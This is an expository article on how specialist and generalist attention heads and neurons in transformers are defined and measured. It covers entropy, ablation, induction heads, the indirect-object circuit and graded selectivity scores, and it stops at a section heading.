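# Specialist and Generalist Components in Transformers: Measuring Specialization on a Continuum

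## What specialist and generalist mean for a head or a neuron

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block, which is made up of simple units called neurons. Designers don't assign roles to these parts, so any division of labour develops during training. Researchers have found some heads in trained models that seem to do one narrow thing, such as pairing a closing bracket with its opening one, and others that contribute to nearly everything the model does. They usually call the first kind specialists and the second kind generalists.

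A component is the unit a study examines, such as a head, a neuron or a whole MLP block. Researchers observe it under several conditions, which may be tasks, languages, topics or classes, and record one number for each. These numbers form the component's response profile. A neuron that fires on French but not on nine other languages has a profile concentrated on one condition, so it is a specialist with respect to language. A neuron that fires about equally on all ten is a generalist. A specialization score quantifies this difference by reducing the profile to a single number.

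### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the architecture from the standpoint of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries from the first layer to the last. No component overwrites this vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that the final vector at position $n$ is a sum:

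$$x_n^{L} = x_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Attn}_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}_n^{l}$$

Here $x_n$ is the token's starting vector, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. A final matrix turns $x_n^{L}$ into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can pass any one term through that matrix and see how much it raises or lowers a given token's logit. The terms are not independent, though, because a late head's input includes the outputs of earlier components.

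An attention head moves information between positions. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$ and $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head reads: it compares the current position with every position so far and yields weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from those positions, and in what form. One part can be loose while the other is strict. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, describe a head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on verse. From the word "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its query-key part matches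 on the vowel sound. Its value-output part then copies the line break quite literally.

A neuron works within a single position. Neuron $u$ adds to the stream

$$g(x_i \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}})\; w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $w_u^{\mathrm{in}}$ is the pattern it detects, $g$ a non-linear function and $w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$ the direction it writes. The direction never changes, only the strength. An MLP block is the sum of thousands of such terms, which makes it a very coarse unit beside a neuron. The models examined by Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, against 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

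### Ways of finding out what a component does

Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component's output to see what the model loses. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on another input. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses ablation on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names and avoid the one that has already appeared twice. It replaces the output of one head at a time with its average and measures how much the model's preference for the correct name weakens. It treats the head whose replacement weakens that preference most as the one that suppresses the repeated name.

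Ferrando and colleagues point out that replacing a head's output with zeros can push a model into internal states it never normally enters, and that later components may compensate for the loss, making the head look less useful than it was. Ablating every component in turn is also slow. Attribution methods avoid this by estimating each component's contribution to an output, for instance by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the gradient of the output. Both techniques help researchers find a circuit, a small set of components thought to be causally responsible for a behaviour.

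A component is polysemantic if it has several unrelated behaviours and monosemantic if it has one. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) relate polysemanticity to what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, and note that in brains, too, the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how the system computes. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network used to separate these features. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

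A difference between heads and neurons affects any specialization score. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them, which is superposition by definition. A head can write its different messages in different directions. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

### Four properties under one name

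Papers use "specialization" to mean at least four properties. Breadth is how many conditions a component serves. Sharpness is how narrowly a head attends. Distinctness is how much a component differs from its neighbours, and importance is how much the model loses without it. "Specialist" and "generalist" properly describe breadth, but many published numbers measure one of the other properties.

Sharpness is the most common substitute, probably because it can be computed from the attention weights alone. The standard measure is entropy, which is low when a head puts its attention on one or two tokens and high when it spreads it out. *RADAR* (2025), a method for detecting whether a model has seen its test questions before, counts a head as "specialized" if its entropy is below a threshold, typically 1.5. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorts 100 heads largely by entropy and by where their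 attention falls, and labels 86 of them "general". The head it names as its clearest specialist has an entropy of 0.298 and attends mostly to the previous token. Such thresholds do not transfer well between contexts of different lengths, because the maximum possible entropy grows with the number of visible tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) avoids this problem by normalizing entropy to run from 0, when all attention falls on one token, to 1, when attention is uniform.

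A head can focus its attention sharply and still be used across many tasks. In Qwen3-0.6B, *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) identifies three heads whose entropy stays below 0.06 on all eleven tasks tested, and four whose entropy stays above 0.5 on all eleven. The low-entropy heads attend to a small neighbourhood whatever the task. By entropy they would be specialists, but the measurement doesn't tie them to any particular task. A stronger example is a head in Llama-3.2-3B that Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six of their tasks. It sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker that opens the text as to the body of the prompt.

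Distinctness is a property of a group of heads, not of a single head. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) defines specialization as the average dissimilarity between the attention patterns of pairs of heads, which is near 0 when the patterns match and near 1 when they have nothing in common. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses the word in a related sense in its mathematical model of training, where heads specialize once they diverge from one another. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) also uses it in a related sense, for a phase in which each head lines up differently with the features planted in the data.

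Distinctness and sharpness often rise together. When Kerce and Fox went from 4 heads to 16 in a small language model of fixed width, their specialization figure rose from 0.42 to 0.85 and average entropy fell from 3.2 to 2.1. But two heads that both put all their attention on the previous token are as sharp as possible and not distinct at all. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) therefore reports both the average entropy of individual heads in an image model and the entropy of all the heads' attention pooled together. With the new training method, the average entropy was lower than in the original model and the pooled entropy was high, so each head covered a small patch of the image and together the heads covered most of it.

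Ablation measures importance. Sagitova and colleagues note that many heads in trained models are redundant, so removing them has little effect, but such a head may still have a narrow profile. A more serious mistake is to call a head a specialist because it proved indispensable on the only task tested. Li and Subramani observe that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case a large ablation effect on that task reveals little about how the model performs it. Importance doesn't track sharpness either. *Copying Before Suppression* identifies name-suppressing heads with the same ablation test in models of three sizes, and the share of attention these heads give to the repeated name is 0.934 in the smallest model, 0.336 in the middle one and 0.527 in the largest.

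Some authors use "specialization" to refer to breadth. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses "domain specialization" for the hypothesis that a head's effect varies with the subject area of the question. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues distinguish differentiation, in which heads become less alike, from specialization, in which they come to serve particular kinds of data.

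### Breadth of use and breadth of operation

Breadth can mean either the range of situations in which a component matters or the range of things it does in them. A head that performs the same copying step in every kind of text is a generalist in the first sense but a specialist in the second.

Luger and colleagues describe what looks like a real case. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps answer multiple-choice questions. When they looked at the ordinary text on which the head is most active, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each setting, its value-output part copied whatever the attended token held. Its query-key part seemed to match a position where the model is about to produce some content with the position that holds that content. The features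 involved differ completely between settings and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, which suggests that they act as the same signal for this head. Their best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but this is tentative because they looked at only a handful of examples and lack a description exact enough to test on the rest.

Another head in the same model is broad in operation. It attends from the second part of a year to the first (the tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776), from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's activations, whereas the multiple-choice head's activations form one continuous cloud. Yet a response profile over topics such as history, technical prose and poetry could well be flat for both heads, because profiles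 over tasks or topics show where a head is used and do not distinguish one general-purpose operation from several unrelated ones.

Heads that perform the same operation may still be used for different things. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer in which two heads perform the same sequence-continuing operation and score almost identically on the training text as a whole. On computer code, one head scores higher, and ablating it does the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

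Neuroscience already has terms for this distinction. Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013), in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, separate a brain circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks it supports. They compare the circuit to a sorting routine that programmers reuse in different software packages. To explain why children who can tell which of their fingers someone has touched also tend to do better at mathematics, they propose that one circuit with a single working serves both abilities. Magnetic stimulation of one region, the left angular gyrus, disrupts both, but that result fits equally well with a rival account in which children link fingers and numbers by counting on their fingers. They could only conjecture what the working is. Researchers can establish a circuit's uses by recording when it is active, but naming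 its operation takes interpretation, and the same holds for heads. For example, "copies the relevant item" is one operation at that level of description but many at a finer one.

### Three views

On the first view, heads and neurons fall into distinct kinds. Induction heads, for example, continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time. If so, a role label captures most of what there is to know about a component, and there are few borderline cases.

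In the second view, specialization is a matter of degree, and components range from those that serve one condition to those that serve all, with no natural break in between. Each role label covers part of that range, so a score can show differences between components that share a label.

According to the third, a single component has no fixed place on any scale, because how broad it appears depends on the inputs, the conditions chosen and what the other components are doing. A stable function would have to belong to some other unit, such as a feature spread over many neurons or a group of heads working together.

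The disagreement is partly empirical. If components come in distinct kinds, their scores should cluster, with gaps between the clusters. If they lie on a continuum, their scores should spread out smoothly, and any cut-off between specialists and generalists will be arbitrary and lose information. On both of these views, but not on the third, a component should keep roughly the same place when the measure or the set of conditions changes. The views also differ on whether a model divides its work among dedicated parts, parts that overlap to varying degrees, or combinations that no inventory of single components would reveal. On the first view, training sorts components into types; on the second, it moves them along a scale; and on the third, it may change which components carry out a function while the function remains.

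## The view that components fall into distinct kinds

A role label such as "induction head" is useful only if it applies beyond a single experiment. Ideally it names the mechanism the head uses to turn its input into its output. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict what the head will do on new text and look for heads of the same kind in other models. The case for distinct kinds rests on a fairly small number of labels that seem to make both possible.

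### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) made an early inventory of head roles in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using models they trained to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each model had an encoder, which processed the English sentence using 48 heads in six layers, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Using an attribution method, they found that a few encoder heads in each layer contributed much more to the output than the rest. They described three roles for these heads, based on where the heads attended.

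A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position is the token just before or just after. A head is syntactic if its largest weight falls on a grammatical partner, such as the subject of a verb, at least 10% more often than a baseline that always guesses the partner's most common distance. In the English–Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head for linking an object to its verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the baseline. For adjectives and nouns, the best head reached 81% against 80%, so no head in that model qualified for that relation.

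The rare-word role has no threshold. In every model, one head in the first layer mattered much more than its neighbours, and it attended to the least frequent words. In the subtitles model, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common tokens.

Many heads had no label but might still have been vital in ways that were harder to describe. To test this, Voita and colleagues multiplied each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which shut off the least useful heads. The full model trained on subtitles scored about 32 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and lost only 0.25 points when 4 of its 48 encoder heads were left. On the harder WMT benchmark data, keeping 10 heads was enough to score within 0.15 points of the full model.

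The heads with clear roles were removed last, and a model cut to 17 heads still had every role. When fewer remained, some functions moved from removed heads to surviving ones, and positional heads started to track syntax as well. This is good evidence that translation needs distinct functions, but weaker evidence that the heads themselves come in distinct types.

Sagitova and colleagues obtained a tidier result in their mathematical model of attention. When the data contain $F$ hidden features and the attention function lets irrelevant heads contribute little, they can remove about $H-F$ of the $H$ heads without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature.

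### How an induction head works

The induction head best supports this view because researchers can describe each step of what it does. Given the tokens "blue fox ran blue", a model that detects the repetition should predict "fox" next. Two heads in different layers work together to produce that prediction.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "fox" it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "blue".
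2. At the second "blue", the induction head's query-key part searches for a position whose preceding token was "blue". It finds "fox", and attends there instead of to the first "blue".
3. The head's value-output part copies the identity of the attended token, which raises the logit of "fox".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Induction heads need at least two layers to follow it, because an attention weight depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "fox" contains no information about the neighbouring token until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

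Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the role by behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens matter here because a head cannot succeed on them by knowing which words usually go together. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that head $h$ gives to the correct token:

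$$\mathrm{PM}(h)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} a^{h}_{ij},\qquad P=\{(i,j): j<i,\; t_{j-1}=t_i\}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens scores about 0.02.

Olsson and colleagues predicted that if one-layer models lack induction heads only because no earlier head can supply the previous token, supplying it another way should let those heads form. They altered the models so that each position's key, the vector that queries match against, could mix in the key of the position before. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens, an improvement they had not shown without the change.

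Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism more directly in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models without MLP blocks, he replaced each head's attention with an exact rule and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head was recovered. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The label "induction head" therefore describes most of what that head did in these very small models, but leaves perhaps a quarter of its effect unexplained.

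In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the weight matrices implementing an induction head have a simple structure, though they studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. In larger models, heads with this label behave in more varied ways. Luger and colleagues computed the same kind of score on ordinary text in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally. Heads in middle layers matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. The score misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

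Olsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scores form a continuum, but add that a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. This is compatible with distinct kinds if the boundaries between kinds can be blurry. It also shows that someone can hold this view without claiming that every head fits a label.

### The heads of the indirect-object circuit

Induction is one role studied in isolation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead tried to account for all the heads behind one behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to do this is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

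They worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. The model processes the original sentence, but along one chosen route between components, a head's output is replaced with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" weakens, that route carried information the model used for the task. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

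| Class | What the heads do | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name to the output | Copy score above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Copy score of 98% once the sign of the output is reversed, against 12% for an average head |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name | Patching these heads moves that attention back towards the repeated name |
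| Duplicate token | Attend from a name's second occurrence to its first | On random tokens, they attend to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | Attend from the second occurrence to the token after the first | Prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens |
| Previous token | Pass information about a token to the next position | On random tokens, they attend mostly to the preceding token |
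| Backup name mover | Take over copying when the name movers are missing | Their direct effect appears after ablation of the name movers |

The copy score in the table is the share of names that appear among the five highest-scoring tokens after being passed through the head's value-output matrix and then the model's final matrix. The test covers 1,000 names and doesn't depend on where the head attends in the original sentences, so it tests the claim that name movers copy names in general.

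The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to predict that repeating the correct name would cause mistakes, since the model appeared to rely on detecting repetition. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted another mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

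Some of their other results fit the idea of distinct kinds less well. The circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the correct name when they replaced everything outside it with averages. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some that produced a gap almost as large as the original preference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so the classes may not be the best units for explaining how the model compensates for removed heads. The backup class is also rather loose, since before ablation four of its eight heads resembled name movers and the other four attended to the names in various other ways.

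### Neuron families

Researchers have also proposed kinds of neuron, each with its own test. An n-gram neuron responds to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Researchers identify one by checking whether a handful of sequences account for nearly all the places in a large body of text where the neuron is active. A positional neuron responds to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token is. The usual test is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active.

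An entropy neuron changes how confident a prediction is while largely preserving the order of the candidate tokens. Its output vector is large but points mostly in directions that the model's final matrix maps to nearly zero, so the neuron has little direct effect on the logits. Its effect comes through the normalization step just before that matrix, which rescales the whole residual stream. When the neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, normalization shrinks the parts that do affect the logits, and the predicted probabilities become more even. A researcher can test for this by examining the weights, then fixing the neuron's activation at different values and checking whether the spread of the probabilities changes while their ranking stays much the same.

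The label "entropy neuron" describes a mechanism, whereas "n-gram neuron" and "positional neuron" describe only what activates the neuron. These families also do not correspond neatly to specialists and generalists. The responses of a neuron that fires on one rare phrase will be concentrated in a few topics, while an entropy neuron could be active on all of them. Sorting components into kinds is therefore different from measuring how specialized they are.

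### Three head roles in logical reasoning

More recent work has looked for roles in larger models. Chen, Yan and Pan (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and later Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their prompts are short logic problems, such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is", which the model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

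In Qwen3, splitting heads occur mainly in early layers and attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a clause and pass it to the clause's last token. Fact-retrieval heads appear from the middle layers onwards and attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

To assign these labels, Chen and colleagues first ablated heads one at a time and kept those whose removal most reduced support for the correct answer, along with the top heads in each layer. They then scored each of these heads for each role. The fact-retrieval score, for instance, depends mainly on how much attention the head gives to the facts. Five other measurements also count, each at most a fifth as much. A large attention weight on the most attended token and a pattern that stays stable across two halves of the data raise the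 score. Attention within the clause, attention to the boundaries between clauses and high entropy lower it.

Each head gets only the label of the role it scores highest on, even if it fits two roles almost equally well or fits none of them well. The procedure can show that the three patterns exist, but it would divide heads into three groups even if they varied smoothly.

Chen and colleagues ablated heads of each role and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. In Qwen3-14B, with the facts first in the prompt, ablating the top 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced this gap by 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the top 64 transmission heads and 0.39 for the top 64 splitting heads. Ablating random heads increased the gap by 0.04. With only eight heads of each role ablated, the reductions were 0.24, 0.34 and 0.09, so transmission heads had the largest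 effect.

However, the random heads came from outside the pool of heads that had already done well in the ablation screening. The comparison confirms on new prompts that the selected heads matter, but it doesn't show that the division into three roles is correct. That would require evidence that ablating each role causes a different kind of failure, which a single measure of support for the correct answer cannot provide. The results were also less clear in models other than Qwen3. In Llama, ablating only eight heads from any one role lowered accuracy to about the same level. In Mistral, ablating random heads did serious damage too.

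Chen and colleagues repeated the labelling with the logical expression placed before the facts.

| Model | Facts first: splitting / transmission / fact-retrieval | Expression first: splitting / transmission / fact-retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

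All three roles appear in every model under both orders, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the taxonomy is general. But a classifier that always assigns the best-fitting of three labels will tend to fill all three categories. The counts are less stable. The number of splitting heads in Qwen3-14B nearly doubles when the same logical content comes in a different order. The totals don't show whether individual heads changed label or different heads passed the screening, but in either case the number of splitting heads depends on the prompt as well as the model.

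### Whether researchers find only the roles they look for

One objection to this view is that researchers choose a task, look for heads that matter on it, and name those heads after what they do there. For example, a "name mover" head moves names because the sentences in the task are about names. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own cases and earlier work that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, and some heads have several behaviours.

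Defenders can reply that some roles turn up in searches that were not looking for them. The pruning procedure in the translation study was not given the role labels, yet it removed the labelled heads last. Wang and colleagues came across induction heads while tracing influence back from the output on a task about names. They noticed a familiar attention pattern and only then ran the standard test on random tokens. Tom Lieberum reported, in another comment published by Olsson and colleagues, that he had applied the published definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads in both.

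Ablation also supports the reply. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial token sequences that a model can predict only by learning their structure from the context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and to slightly above chance in a model of 3 billion. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. The task is close to the one that defines induction heads, so the result is stronger evidence that these heads are necessary for predicting such sequences than that they do nothing else.

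A head that passes the standard test may still do something unexpected in a particular circuit. In the indirect-object task, the induction heads mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred. When Wang and colleagues altered this position signal in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the model's preference for the correct name dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that effect. The induction label correctly predicted where these heads attend and that they can copy, but not how the rest of the model uses their output.

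Not every apparent rediscovery is independent, and this matters more now that AI agents do some interpretability research. An agent that reports finding the heads of the indirect-object circuit may be recalling them from published work, with errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists these heads and explains their roles as published knowledge. GPT-5 attributes the original work to Anthropic, although it came from Redwood Research and Berkeley, and describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, when they redirect the attention of the name-mover heads.

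Task-specific lists of head types have much less independent support than induction heads do. *A Implies B*, an earlier circuit study of propositional reasoning in Mistral and Gemma models, divides the relevant heads into four families: locating, mover, processing and decision heads. Chen and colleagues used a different method on a broader set of logic problems and found three roles. Both studies included Mistral-7B. Some of their categories may overlap, since both schemes include heads that move information and heads that retrieve it. But if the kinds were as distinct as this view requires, two searches in the same model on closely related tasks should have produced lists that are easier to match.

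## How to build a graded score, and the case for a continuum

Sorting components by role assumes that distinct kinds exist, but a graded score doesn't require that assumption. If the scores form clusters, researchers can still use them to assign labels. But they can't tell from the label "specialist" how narrow a component was, or whether it only just qualified. Even researchers who expect to find distinct kinds therefore have a reason to measure on a continuum.

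### Components between the extremes

The stronger claim is that most components lie between pure specialist and pure generalist. A single category can cover a wide range of heads. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* gives separate labels to heads with entropy below 1 or above 4, so its 86 "general" heads can have any entropy in between. A head has an entropy of 1 if it spreads its attention evenly over about 3 tokens, and 4 if it spreads it evenly over about 55.

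Those figures describe sharpness, but breadth also has intermediate cases. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme in which a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can be linked to one, two or three languages. Of the neurons it links to Chinese, 57.6% are also linked to Japanese, so a scheme that allowed only single-language neurons would miss most of them.

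The results are similar for larger units. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *RouterInterp* (2026) takes the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when an expert is used and groups them by meaning. If an expert handled a single subject, its features would all fall into one group. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, slightly fewer than random assignment would produce. These experts are therefore near, but not at, the generalist end of the scale.

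Even a component whose weights fit one condition can respond to others. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small standalone MLPs on data from 25 clusters. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lined up closely with the directions that mattered in one cluster, and computed the share of its activation energy (mean squared activation) that came from that cluster. A neuron equally active on all clusters would score 0.04. Specialized neurons averaged 0.44 with the GELU activation function, 0.65 with ReLU and 0.95 with a gated version of ReLU, so how close neurons come to the specialist end depends partly on the architecture.

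Heads can also be graded by importance. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) ranks the 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B by how much they help the model recognize or learn a task from examples in the prompt. Removing different percentages of the top-ranked heads showed that heads at different ranks contribute additively and to varying degrees, so a handful of exceptional heads did not account for the whole effect. However, this ranking measures importance within a role, and a head that contributes weakly to one task could still be a specialist.

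Some evidence favours a sharper division. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds that each of three small language models has exactly one head that is extremely selective for the previous token. But in the largest of the three, induction is spread across more heads, each less selective. One role may therefore have a single highly selective head, while selectivity for another declines gradually across heads.

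*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri et al., 2026) studies neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. As models grow, these shared neurons become more selective, and the gap between them and the other, less selective neurons widens. The number of shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many shared ones. The widening gap is a difficulty for the view that selectivity forms a single continuum. It doesn't rule out a continuum, though, because the study groups neurons by whether they recur across models, and the averages of two groups can move apart while their individual scores still overlap.

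Biologists have faced the same question about genes, since some are active in one tissue and others in all. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* (Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi, 2016) compared nine graded scores and found that each gave a distribution with two peaks and few genes in between. *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* applies one of those scores to 18,234 genes and also finds peaks at both ends, but describes the intermediate class as substantial. A continuous score can therefore reveal clusters where they exist, and a distribution with two peaks can still have many cases in the middle.

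### The recipe

The steps are the same for a head, a neuron or an MLP block.

1. Choose the conditions, such as tasks, languages or topics. The score will describe the component's breadth only over these.
2. Choose what to measure in each condition. This could be a neuron's activation, the attention a head pays to some kind of token, or the drop in the model's performance when the component is ablated.
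3. Choose a baseline, meaning the value to expect when the condition makes no difference, and subtract it.
4. Average the result over many examples of each condition. The $K$ averages $r_1,\dots,r_K$ form the response profile.
5. Normalize the profile by dividing each entry by the total, $p_k = r_k/\sum_j r_j$. The entries are now shares that add up to one.
6. Reduce the profile to one number with one of the formulas below.
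7. Shuffle the condition labels among the examples, repeat steps 4 to 6 many times, and see how often chance alone gives a score as extreme as the real one.

The score's meaning depends on the measurement used. Activation is easy to record, but a neuron can be active on text where later layers don't use its output. Ablation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that fixing a unit in their image networks at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. They used zero for their experiments, and a profile built with averages might have looked different.

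The choice of baseline can by itself determine whether a neuron looks specialized. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tasks are (5, 1, 1, 1), and its activation on text unrelated to any of them is also 1. Subtracting this baseline gives (4, 0, 0, 0), so a neuron that seemed to respond a little to everything now looks like a perfect specialist. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) includes this principle among its six tests for measures of concentration, requiring that adding the same positive constant to every entry make an uneven profile look less concentrated. A score that passes this test will understate specialization whenever a researcher leaves a constant background in the data.

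Some words are far more common than others, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares the tokens an expert receives with the average for its layer. An expert that receives the same mixture as the layer average scores 0. *TopK Language Models* (2025) treats each word in the vocabulary as a condition and computes the entropy of a neuron's responses across words. However, its formula divides the summed response to a word by the number of tokens in the whole corpus instead of by the number of times that word occurs. A common word therefore gets a larger share than a rare word that excites the neuron just as strongly each time it occurs.

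### Formulas for turning a profile into a number

Morcos and colleagues adapted the selectivity index from neuroscience. It compares the largest response with the mean of all the others:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\mathrm{rest}}}{r_{\max}+\bar r_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 when the component responds equally to every condition and 1 when it responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator so that the index is 0, not undefined, for a unit that never fires.

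Entropy uses the whole profile:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,\qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}}=e^{H}$$

Shares of zero add nothing to the sum. $H$ ranges from 0, when the entire response falls on one condition, to $\ln K$, when the response is spread evenly across all $K$ conditions. The same formula measures sharpness when applied to attention weights and breadth when applied to a profile over conditions.

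$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of conditions. Ecologists use the same quantity to count species, and *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains it as the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the actual collection. A component with $N_{\mathrm{eff}} = 2$ spreads its response as widely as one that responds equally to two conditions.

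The participation ratio is another effective count:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k r_k\right)^2}{\sum_k r_k^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

It also runs from 1 to $K$, but squaring the shares reduces the influence of weak responses. Both counts belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, and at $q=2$ it is the participation ratio. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest share.

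The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, works on the entries sorted from smallest to largest, $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(K)}$:

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_j r_j}\left(\frac{K-k+\tfrac12}{K}\right)$$

The Gini index is 0 for a uniform profile and $1-1/K$ for a component that responds to only one of $K$ conditions. Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index met all six of their criteria.

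### Five components on four tasks

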